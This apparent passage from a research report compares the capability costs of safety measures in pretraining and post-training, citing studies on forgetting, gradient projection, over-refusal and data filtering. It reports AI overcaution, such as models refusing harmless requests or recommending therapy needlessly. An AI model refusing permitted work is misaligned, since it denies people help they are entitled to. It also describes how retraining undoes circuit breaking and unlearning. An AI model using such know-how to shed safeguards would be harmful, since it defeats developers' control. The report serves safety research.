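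Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured how a model's other abilities changed as they trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness. As the reward for those two qualities rose, the model, a small open one called OpenLLaMA-3B, kept getting worse at translation and reading comprehension, while its common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. The team compared several remedies, including early stopping, penalties on weight changes, and training only a small set of added weights (LoRA). All of them reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward.

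The best trade-off came from averaging the weights from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Moving α from 0 to 1 goes from the old model to the new one, so a developer can try many trade-offs without retraining. Averaging the two models beat replaying pretraining text on two of three groups of tests, even when the team replayed up to four times as much text as it used for RLHF. The replayed text was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining corpus, probably too little to cover everything the model could forget.

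### Safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and safety training can damage that reasoning too. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model built from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They tried two kinds of examples: DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with the same short piece of thinking and a flat refusal, and SafeChain, which has long, varied reasoning. The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and other mathematics problems (MATH500), and how often the models gave harmful answers to 1,000 dangerous questions.

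| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made a Qwen model far more willing to answer dangerous questions. Safety training on the DirectRefusal dataset fixed this almost completely, but left the model worse at reasoning than the original Qwen model. Training on the SafeChain dataset instead lowered its average reasoning score by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original.

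Results varied just as much for two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only one point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain reasoning. But it reduced that model's rate of harmful answers only from 51% to 42%. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by eight points and made it no safer.

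These results can't show which kind of data reduces capability less for a given amount of safety, because the two led to such different levels of safety. DirectRefusal might have done much less damage if Huang and colleagues had stopped training when it matched SafeChain's safety. They also had no control trained on harmless examples with equally short thinking, so it's hard to tell whether the model lost reasoning ability or learned to think too briefly about everything. AIME has only 30 questions, so a ten-point drop is three questions.

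Safety fine-tuning took little compute. On eight GPUs, fine-tuning on DirectRefusal took ten minutes and on SafeChain fifteen, or about 1.3 and 2 GPU-hours. A developer can therefore try many sets of safety data. Later researchers have done so, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Some distilled safety examples from existing reasoning models, and others froze the weights that matter most for reasoning. One team got a better trade-off with shorter reasoning, which suggests that DirectRefusal's brevity was not the only problem.

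Newer models also become less safe when they reason. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models that can answer with or without thinking first. Turning thinking on, with the same weights, raised the share of unsafe answers from 32% to 41% at 1.7 billion parameters and from 18% to 20% at 8 billion, though the second difference could be chance.

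They also tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training. The ordinary chat version was safest straight after supervised fine-tuning, when it gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of prompts on the AILuminate test. By the end of reinforcement learning, the rate was 9.8% for the chat version and 15.3% for the reasoning version. Both were still much safer than the pretrained model, which gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts. A developer who does safety training early in post-training may therefore have to repeat some of it later.

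Latif and colleagues repaired the safety of a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model using only 30 training prompts. Their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their answers, and moves the weights towards the copies that did best. At each step it also pulls the weights back towards their starting values, much as a KL penalty restrains the model's outputs. The model became safer and kept most of its accuracy on mathematics. But the same Claude model graded the answers in training and in the final test, so some of the improvement may be specific to that grader.

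Trying to preserve safety while a customer fine-tunes a model can reduce capability too. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tested SafeLoRA, a popular method for preserving safety this way. It made Llama models safer but consistently lowered their accuracy on the customer's task. Results for Qwen models were mixed, and one model became both less safe and less accurate when fine-tuned on science questions.

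### How much ordinary post-training forgets

Commercial post-training involves much more than five passes over a thousand refusals. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models, each with one model from before a stage of training and one from after. Most were used as their makers released them. They counted the questions each model got right before the stage and wrong after it, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. An average score would hide many of these losses, because a model that forgets 15 answers out of 100 and learns 15 others keeps the same average.

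Instruction tuning, which teaches a pretrained model to follow requests, caused low to moderate forgetting (moderate means 10–20% of questions). The worst losses were in culture and general knowledge. Reasoning training that started from a pretrained model caused similar forgetting but brought large gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models generally forgot less. This fits Bai and colleagues' results, in which large models improved at most things but not at recalling trivia.

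Harmon and colleagues found much less forgetting in widely used models than academic experiments on sequential training usually show, so the losses in *Safety Tax* are probably a poor estimate of what a careful developer would lose. But their comparison covers each stage of post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the forgetting came from safety examples.

They also found that merging models does not reliably prevent forgetting, which weakens the case for Lin and colleagues' remedy. Averaging may work well for one small model after one round of RLHF but fail in a longer pipeline.

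### Removing the conflict from each update

KL penalties and weight averaging hold back the whole safety update, including the parts that do no harm. Sun and colleagues tried to remove only the harmful part. Their method, *orthogonal gradient projection*, has four steps:

1. Choose a small set of examples for each ability to protect. They used about 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
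2. Every few training steps, compute the gradient for each set and convert these gradients into perpendicular directions *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, each of length 1.
3. Subtract from the safety gradient whatever part of it lies along those directions:

$$\tilde g = g_{\text{safe}} - \sum_j \langle g_{\text{safe}}, u_j \rangle\, u_j$$

4. Update the weights with what remains.

In the two-weight example, projection changes the safety gradient from (1, −2) to (1.5, −1.5). A small step then no longer affects the general loss, and it still lowers the safety loss by 0.45, which is 90% of the original 0.5.

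The team tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 10,000 safety examples, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The table gives percentage scores, with the two averages calculated from the individual tests.

| Test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
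| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| HHH (choosing helpful, honest answers) | 88.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AdvGLUE (deliberately altered text) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
| Average of these six | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 |
| Average of four safety tests | 55.8 | 88.4 | 87.8 |

Projection cut the tax from 5.1 points to 1.9 at almost the same average safety. On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, it cut the tax from 6.3 points to 1.4, again with nearly equal safety. This is unusually good evidence because few studies of the tax compare methods at matched safety.

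If the six tests behave like one benchmark with α = 1 on Ho and colleagues' scale, the Qwen model's slowdown fell from a factor of about 3.4 to 1.6. At the sixfold yearly rate of progress, this shortens the delay from about eight months to three. Developers would have little reason to make up the loss with more pretraining, though, because an extra hour of fine-tuning recovers most of it. In a test that used only supervised fine-tuning, training took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 1 hour 49 minutes without it.

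The paper's summary figure, which averages each test's percentage change from the starting model, is less informative. By that measure, projection raised the gain on Qwen from 34.0% to 42.7%, but most of that difference comes from SimpleQA, where scores are so low that 2.5 points is a very large relative change. The recovery in instruction-following matters more to users.

Sun and colleagues also tried mixing in general data and averaging the weights. On Qwen, these methods brought the general average to 54.1 and 54.5, close to the result with projection, but the safety average fell to 73.7 and 77.6. Both methods kept more general ability partly by reducing safety.

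Projection protects only the abilities that the developer thinks to include. When the team used helpfulness examples alone in a DPO run, SimpleQA fell to 1.9%, compared with 3.2% when they used truthfulness examples alone. In the table above, MMLU dropped further with projection than without it. The directions also go out of date as the weights change, and SimpleQA ended at 1.5% when the team computed them only once. The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters.

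*SAVeR²* applies a similar idea to models of up to 671 billion parameters. It changes the safety gradient only when that gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient, whereas Sun and colleagues' version always removes the overlap, even when the safety step would have improved general ability. *SAVeR²* reports better safety, fewer needless refusals and no loss of general reasoning.

Strong conflicts are harder to handle because projection then removes most of the safety gradient. *SAVeR²* deals with this by training on the reasoning problems that conflict least with safety. But the problems it leaves out may exercise the skills that safety training damages most.

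### Refusals of harmless requests

A safety-trained model can keep all its knowledge and still be less useful. It might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the question contains the word "kill". Researchers call this problem *over-refusal*. Mathematics and science tests don't detect it because they rarely contain anything that sounds dangerous.

Bai and colleagues found that early versions of their assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest unhappiness. They traced the problem to their harmlessness data, which they had collected by asking people to pick the *more* harmful of two answers. The model therefore learned what to avoid but never saw a thoughtful reply to a difficult request. A flat refusal scored well and was easy to learn. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary helpfulness prompts.

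In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured the cost in newer models. They gave harmless requests that sound sensitive to four open models of 27 to 72 billion parameters and to copies whose weights they had edited to remove the tendency to refuse. Another language model then chose the more helpful answer in each pair. The *safety cost* is how often it preferred the edited copy's answer.

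On the hardest set of requests, most of the capability loss came from refusals. On the other two sets, the original and edited models refused about equally often, but the judge still found a loss. The safety-trained models answered with fewer practical steps and less complete coverage, which counting refusals alone would not have shown.

Safety training usually reduced helpfulness more in languages other than English. In most of the models, safety improved by nearly the same amount in Chinese as in English, but helpfulness fell more in Chinese. Qwen3's safety training barely worked in some languages, which is the only reason it seemed to lose little helpfulness in them.

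These figures aren't directly comparable to points on a benchmark. If the judge must always pick a winner, two equally good models would each win half the time, so a safety cost of 50% would mean no loss. The edited copies also stand in for models that never had safety training, and the editing may have changed other things.

How much over-refusal matters depends on who is using the model. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. If such requests are 1% of what the general public asks, the model needlessly refuses one request in a thousand. At a poison-control centre, where they might be half of all requests, it would needlessly refuse one in twenty.

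### Whether the tax is zero or negative

Post-training makes models so much more useful that "tax" can seem the wrong word. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF helped users more than making a model a hundred times larger, with under 2% of the compute. Bai and colleagues found that their large models improved on most tests, and wrote that alignment training had "essentially no cost to performance". On this view, developers don't need to be persuaded to do such training, because a model without it would sell badly.

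The weakness in this argument is that RLHF trains a model both to be helpful, which customers want anyway, and to be harmless, which sometimes means not doing what the customer asks. InstructGPT's success provides little evidence of how much capability harmlessness training removes, because its trainers put helpfulness first. The model usually followed harmful instructions, and when asked to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3.

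Bai and colleagues found that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. A preference model trained only on judgments about helpfulness did worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and vice versa. The conflict was weaker in larger models. When the team gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

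The capability lost to harmlessness training is therefore the difference between a model trained to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless. Suppose a pretrained model scores 50, a helpful-only version scores 62, and a version with both kinds of training scores 60. The last version scores ten points higher than the pretrained model but two points lower than the helpful-only model, which is what a developer indifferent to safety would release.

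Some of the reported bonus may not be new ability. RLHF improved the programming scores of Bai and colleagues' large models, but a well-written prompt raised scores slightly more without RLHF. Even a safety measure that raises capability can carry a tax if the developer could have gained more by spending the same money on something else.

None of this rules out a negative tax, where a measure could improve both safety and ability and take fewer resources than any other way to get that ability. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. For harmlessness training in current models, that means comparing each model with a helpful-only version, which developers seldom release.

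## Experiments that compare the two stages directly

Few researchers have applied both a pretraining and a post-training safety measure to comparable models. In the experiments on removing dangerous knowledge, both kinds of measure did little harm to general ability, but the pretraining measures were much harder to undo. In the experiments on behaviour, the choice of pretraining data sometimes reduced and sometimes increased the capability a model lost in post-training.

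### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

The closest comparison comes from *Deep Ignorance*, for which O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their early safety measure was to filter documents about dual-use biology out of the training data. They used two filters, both of which first checked each document against a list of technical terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 8% of the pretraining documents contained enough of these terms to be flagged. The stronger filter removed every flagged document. The weaker one did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it passed flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those the classifier judged harmless.

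The classifier read only the suspect documents, so it used about 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training the model. Filtering took a larger share of GPU time. It occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 GPU-hours to train a model of the same size on about the same amount of text, so by this measure filtering adds about 14%. This share is probably higher because the first filtering step is a word search, which runs on ordinary processors and leaves the GPUs idle. A developer could run that step on machines without GPUs and reuse the filtered corpus for later models.

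The late measure was *circuit breaking*, which trains small sets of added weights to leave the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text. On text about the dangerous subject, the training aims to make that activity perpendicular to what it was, which scrambles the information the model would need to answer. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a version that disturbs the model's internal activity during training in ways that tend to bring out the unwanted knowledge.

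The team had to change the safety test, WMDP-Bio, before using it, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, while random guessing would score 25%. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

Filtering and circuit breaking had similarly small effects on general ability. Circuit breaking suppressed the dangerous knowledge slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the model rated answers separately. The two methods were therefore only roughly matched on safety, and neither clearly lost less capability than the other. For a developer who already has a trained model, circuit breaking takes much less compute and time because it needs no new pretraining run.

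The result changes if the safety target includes resistance to retraining. After 305 million tokens of further training on biology papers, the filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking failed after less than a tenth as much training, and even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles removed its effect. Because circuit breaking didn't meet the target, its tax at that target is undefined.

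Filtering alone, however, did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 biology questions whose answers appear in the abstracts of research papers. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, while models with both filtering and circuit breaking largely did not. None of the models withstood retraining combined with supplied information.

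The team also added biology papers with deliberate errors to midtraining, to replace the missing knowledge with false knowledge. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the safety test, perhaps because it taught them enough of the vocabulary to guess well.

None of the models were instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show how either measure affects needless refusals or tool use. Tool use matters for judging the result. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued in a footnote that a model that has to look up dangerous information gives little extra help, because a person could use the same search tool directly.

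Kyle O'Brien has since rejected that argument. In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because users can still train the missing knowledge back in or supply it in the prompt. The footnote had relied too much on the chatbots of 2025. By late 2026, AI agents were helping O'Brien a great deal even with work O'Brien already knew how to do, so access to the same information no longer seemed a good reason to expect little benefit from a model. O'Brien thought *Deep Ignorance* had been too optimistic and worried that companies were treating filtering as a complete solution. O'Brien thought aggressive filtering might work for a time but would stop working as models improved.

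Despite this warning, the comparison with circuit breaking still holds, because circuit breaking did worse under retraining. But the warning does mean that both measures might miss a realistic safety target for a capable open-weight model, however much capability developers give up.

### Buying durability with compute

In smaller experiments, early removal also lasted longer. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested models with 28 million parameters and found that filtering lasted best when every unwanted document had a label. A late unlearning method called RMU suppressed the unwanted knowledge best at first, but retraining undid most of that suppression. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, token filtering was ten times as resistant to retraining as a leading unlearning method.

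In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured this for models with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Besides filtering and RMU, they tested *selective gradient masking*, which sets aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and allows text on that subject to change only that part. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero. The table shows how much biology text each model needed to catch up with an untreated one.

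| Method | When it acts | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | After pretraining | 13 million tokens |
| Filter for biology | Before pretraining | 85 million tokens |
| Filter for biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | Before pretraining | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | During pretraining | 92 million tokens |

The broad filter removed three more fields than the narrow one but added only 7 million tokens of resistance, too little to justify the loss for a developer who values those fields. Gradient masking matched the broad filter's resistance and left the model with more general ability for the same amount of forgetting. It also works better with missing labels, because unlabelled biology text still tends to change mainly the reserved part of the network. However, a model trained this way needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general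 performance, equivalent to about 12 days of algorithmic progress at the sixfold yearly rate.

A developer can also make unlearning more durable after pretraining. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* starts from a model that has been through unlearning, adds random noise to the weights of a copy, and trains the copy to imitate the original on harmless text. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the copy needs proportionally more training to recover its useful abilities. The two extremes are ordinary unlearning, which takes little compute but is fragile, and pretraining again on filtered data, which takes a lot of compute and lasts longest. Between these extremes, a developer can use more noise and more training to get more durability.

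This weakens the usual contrast between an early measure that takes a lot of compute and a late one that takes little. Late removal takes little compute mostly because it leaves the knowledge in the weights. If the safety target requires that knowledge to be gone, late removal takes more compute, while filtering before the first pretraining run seems to add little, since the developer has to do that run anyway.

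### Feedback during pretraining or afterwards

An older experiment compared how the two stages affect models' behaviour. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*) trained models with 124 million parameters to avoid offensive text, avoid revealing personal information, and follow a Python style guide. They used automatic scorers in place of human judgement.

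Their best early method was *conditional training*. A scorer rates each sentence or line of code in the corpus, and the developer puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns from both kinds of text, and the developer then prompts it with the "good" marker when using it. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining, on a scale from 0 to 1.

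For the late arm, the team took ordinary models 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining and used the same feedback for the remaining text. Every model therefore trained on about 3.3 billion tokens, so this is one of the few comparisons at equal training compute. The table shows the results for personal information.

| When the model received feedback | Items of personal information per 1,000 characters |
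|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 1.3 |
| Last half of training | 1.8 |
| Last tenth of training | 2.3 |

No late run matched the early score on any of the three tasks. Within this budget, we therefore again can't measure how much capability the late measure would sacrifice to reach the level of safety that conditional training reached. The comparison also favored the late runs in one respect, since they spent a larger share of training on fine-tuning than developers at the time, who typically spent under 2%.

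Conditional training had little effect on performance on language tasks. It slightly beat ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage and came close to it on a set of classification tasks. Korbak and colleagues found a wider gap on programming between ordinary pretraining and most of the methods that used feedback. Filtering reduced capability more than any other early method on two of the three tasks. The researchers repeated the documents that passed the filter to keep the number of training tokens fixed, and this repetition may explain part of the loss.

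Scoring the corpus for toxicity added about a third to the compute, because the scorer was as large as the model being trained. That fraction shrinks as the trained model grows, as it does with filtering.

The experiment supports early feedback, but it doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. The early model had feedback on ten times as much text as the late model, which received it only in the last tenth of training. The late model's feedback also came through supervised training. The team tried reinforcement learning but left it out because it did worse, and developers have since made it central to post-training. Because the experiment used small models and predates reasoning models, it is weak evidence about which stage now allows safety training with less loss of capability.

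### Toxic text in the pretraining corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that removing toxic text from pretraining data altogether gave worse results than keeping some of it. They trained a series of 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from zero to 25%, and they trained two models at each level.

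They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was *steering*, which finds directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to toxicity and pushes the activity away from them as the model generates text. Another was DPO on ordinary preference data. The table shows toxicity, from 0 to 100, on prompts that tend to provoke abusive output, and loss on ordinary web text, where higher loss means a weaker model.

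| Pretraining text | Late measure | Toxicity | Loss | Loss above the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 31.2 | 2.60 | – |
| 10% toxic | None | 46.1 | 2.62 | 0.02 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 20.4 | 2.72 | 0.12 |
| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 20.1 | 2.65 | 0.05 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 13.3 | 2.88 | 0.28 |
| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 14.3 | 2.85 | 0.25 |
| Clean | DPO | 29.7 | 2.71 | 0.11 |
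| 10% toxic | DPO | 13.0 | 2.73 | 0.13 |

Bringing toxicity down to about 20 raises the clean model's loss by 0.12. The model trained with toxic data reaches the same toxicity with a total increase of 0.05, of which 0.02 comes from the data and 0.03 from the steering. On the illustrative curve used earlier, where ten times the compute lowers loss by 10%, these increases correspond to slowdown factors of about 2.7 and 1.5. The toxic text also made the corpus about a tenth larger, which raises the second factor to about 1.7.

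At a stricter target, the advantage of toxic data nearly disappears for steering. Steering to a toxicity of 13 or 14 raises the loss by 0.28 for the clean model and 0.25 for the model pretrained with toxic data. The difference between the models is much larger with DPO, which hardly improved the clean model but brought the model with toxic data down to a toxicity of 13.0 at almost the same loss. The best method to apply after pretraining therefore depends on the pretraining data as well as the target.

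Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A network represents many more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. For a concept *i* with direction *v*ᵢ, a vector of length 1, they define its entanglement as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A concept's entanglement is its overlap with the most similar other concept. At an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units along an unrelated concept, compared with 0.3 units at an overlap of 0.3. In a toy network with four internal dimensions, adding more examples of a rare concept made it less entangled. The full-sized models were consistent with this result, as simple classifiers detected toxicity from internal activity more accurately in the model trained on 25% toxic text.

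After DPO, toxicity fell from 29.7 with clean pretraining data to 13.0 when 10% of the data was toxic, then rose to 16.0 at 20%. A developer would have to find the best share by experiment, and it may be quite different for a larger model. The approach also depends on keeping steering or DPO in place. Without either, the model trained with 10% toxic text is about 50% more toxic than the one trained on clean data, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch steering off.

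### Early exposure to post-training data

The experiments described so far changed what a model learned about the unwanted subject or behaviour. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested the simpler change of showing the model some of its post-training data during pretraining.

One experiment used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, trained in three stages. The models were first pretrained on web text, about 10 billion tokens for the smaller one, and then post-trained on either music text or instructions. In the third stage, they were fine-tuned on something else, such as chemistry, as a customer might do. The experiment tested how much of what the models learned in the second stage remained after the third.

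When the team let post-training run until it stopped helping, mixing in the data early made almost no difference to how well the models learned it. After the customer's fine-tuning, however, the models that had seen the data early had forgotten less of it. A developer who tested the models only before that fine-tuning would conclude that the early data had little effect.

The team then fixed the total amount of music text and varied how much went into each stage. Putting all of it in post-training gave the best result at release. Moving some into pretraining made that result worse but improved the result after later fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues conclude that a developer who cares about durability should split the data between the two stages.

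Early exposure also reduced the damage that post-training did to general ability, measured by loss on ordinary web text. This is the closest result to showing that safety work in pretraining reduces the capability lost to safety work in post-training. The amount of extra text was small, since the music collections in the controlled tests had 30 to 300 million tokens, or 0.3% to 3% of pretraining.

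A simple linear network suggests why timing could matter. Suppose a feature's strength is the product of two weights, *a* and *b*, and post-training is trying to raise it to β. The error is (*ab* − β)², so the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a} = 2(ab-\beta)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial b} = 2(ab-\beta)\,a$$

If both weights are zero when post-training begins, both gradients are also zero and the feature never develops. The network then has to learn the new task by altering features it also uses for other things, which harms general ability and leaves the new skill vulnerable to later changes. Mixing a share α of the post-training data into pretraining gives the feature an effective strength of αβ. If that strength is large enough for the network to learn the feature, post-training can build on a separate feature that later training on an unrelated subject doesn't change.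 This account is idealised, because real language models aren't linear and their weights rarely start at exactly zero.

Music and general instructions are very different from safety training, and the team did not test preference training or reinforcement learning as the later stage. The result is a good reason to try mixing refusals or other safety examples into pretraining, but it doesn't show how much they would help.

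*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) argues that fine-tuning is not the cheaper way to add specialist knowledge once the developer counts the cost of running the model for every user. A model that gets this knowledge only from fine-tuning must be larger to match one that saw the specialist text in pretraining. The argument is about ordinary capabilities, but if it also held for safety, part of the cost of adding safety in post-training would come from running the model, and a comparison of training budgets would not include it.

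### Why the two taxes cannot simply be added

In the earlier notation, the loss from late training alone is Φ(0, 0) − Φ(0, *s*). After an early measure, the loss from the same late training is Φ(*s*, 0) − Φ(*s*, *s*). The difference is the interaction between the stages:

$$I = [\Phi(s,0) - \Phi(s,s)] - [\Phi(0,0) - \Phi(0,s)]$$

The tax on using both measures is the early tax plus the late tax plus an interaction term, *I*. A negative *I* means that the early measure reduces the late tax. In the steering experiment, late training to a toxicity of about 20 raised the loss by 0.03 after the change in data and by 0.12 without it, so *I* was −0.09. A developer who measured the two stages separately and added the results would have estimated a total tax of 0.14, when it was 0.05.

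The table collects the effects that researchers have measured.

| Change to the pretraining data | Effect on later training | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% toxic text added | Steering and DPO reduce toxicity at a lower loss of ability | Li, Chen and colleagues |
| Some post-training data mixed in | Post-training harms general ability less and lasts longer | Feng and colleagues |
| Medical tokens filtered out | Refusal training on medicine works better | Rathi and Radford |
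| Medical documents filtered out | Refusal training spills over to ordinary questions | Rathi and Radford |
| Only the safest web pages kept | The model ends up slightly less safe after further fine-tuning | Maini and colleagues |

O'Brien and colleagues offer an explanation for part of this pattern. Knowledge such as how to grow a virus is precise and comes from few documents, so a model trained without those documents doesn't learn it. A tendency such as rudeness or obeying harmful requests needs no precise knowledge, and a model may have to learn about it to avoid it. If this explanation is right, filtering should work well for dangerous knowledge and badly for behaviour. Sam and colleagues' results provide some support, since the one of their four models trained only on safe text was the least safe before instruction tuning.

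The explanation is incomplete, because Rathi and Radford's two filters removed the same kind of knowledge but had opposite effects on refusal training. A filter's precision seems to matter as well as what it removes. The explanation also doesn't predict how large an effect will be, and neither Tice and colleagues nor OpenAI measured the effect for alignment pretraining.

Ranking the stages has the same problem as adding them together, because a developer can use both. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall, so comparing only which of the two reduces capability less would leave out the most useful option.

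### The missing experiment

No published experiment has varied both the pretraining and post-training safety measures in one family of models, checked the results against one safety target, and included the reasoning training that current models go through. Such an experiment could work as follows.

1. Choose one aim and one test. For dangerous knowledge, the team could use a harmless stand-in such as medicine and count the correct, usable answers each finished model gives.
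2. Pretrain models at four doses of the early measure, including zero, with the same number of tokens in each. For a filter, the doses would be four thresholds, with suitable text replacing whatever the filter removes.
3. Put every pretrained model through the same instruction tuning and reasoning training, with four strengths of safety training, including none.
4. Measure several areas of capability for each of the 16 combinations, including neighbouring subjects, long agentic tasks and needless refusals.
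5. For each safety target, find the combination that reaches it with the smallest total loss, in effective compute. Repeat the search with retraining included in the target.

An experiment would need to test at least four doses. If Li, Chen and colleagues had tested only clean data and 20% toxic text, they would have seen an improvement after DPO but missed the better result at 10%. Sam and colleagues found that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data, so estimates from a straight line between two doses could be badly wrong.

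The design needs fewer pretraining runs than it has combinations, because a team can copy each pretrained model and give the copies different post-training. With two seeds, it takes eight pretraining runs and 32 rounds of post-training. Pretraining would cost about $280,000 at the scale of the alignment pretraining experiment, where each run cost about $35,000. Post-training would add about $112,000 if each round takes a tenth as much compute as a pretraining run, which is roughly the proportion in Olmo 3's final runs.

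Models that size, trained on so little text, may be too weak to benefit much from reasoning training. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on more than ten times as much text. Matching that would raise the total cost to about $4 million, which is a lot for a university but very little for a company that trains frontier models. A team could save most of the post-training compute by putting safety training last, so that all four strengths share one round of reasoning training. But the experiment would then not show whether reasoning training weakens earlier safety training, as Latif and colleagues observed in Olmo 3.

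Copying the models also makes the interaction easier to measure than the early tax. Chance differences between pretraining runs affect Φ(*s*, 0) and Φ(*s*, *s*) in much the same way, because both come from the same pretrained model, so most of that noise cancels in the subtraction. The remaining noise comes mainly from post-training, which a team can feasibly repeat. The early tax is a difference between separate pretraining runs, so their noise does not cancel.

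To learn how the results change with scale, the team would repeat the grid at two or three smaller sizes. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* did something similar for specialist data, fitting curves to a few pilot runs to predict the best share of that data for a given compute budget. Its formula adds two terms, one that falls during training as the model learns and one that grows as the model overfits to a small collection it sees repeatedly. Synthetic safety documents are often a small collection too, so the same kind of curve might predict the dose at which they begin to do harm.

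## Costs that depend on when the decision is made

Two safety measures that lower a model's test scores equally can differ in how many models they affect and how long mistakes take to correct. A developer chooses the pretraining data months before there is a product to test, and that choice affects every model built on the pretrained base. A post-training decision usually affects one model, and the developer can revise it in days or weeks. Benchmark scores measure only the finished model, so they leave out the work of correcting mistakes along the way.

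### The compute bill for a current model

Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). That total includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). In a reply to that post, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, took more.

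Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia H100 chips, rents them for $2 an hour and gets 40% of their peak speed, which is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The run then takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 9.9\times10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 70 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

and costs about $140 million. A safety measure that adds 1% to the compute takes 700,000 chip-hours and costs $1.4 million. On a cluster of 25,000 chips, the whole run lasts about 117 days and the extra 1% adds just over one day.

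These prices are only illustrative, because newer chips do the same work for less and the prices leave out salaries and failed experiments. Larger runs are also coming. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run, which the company has put off until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. On the same assumptions, 1% of that computation would cost $21 million.

### What it costs to correct a mistake

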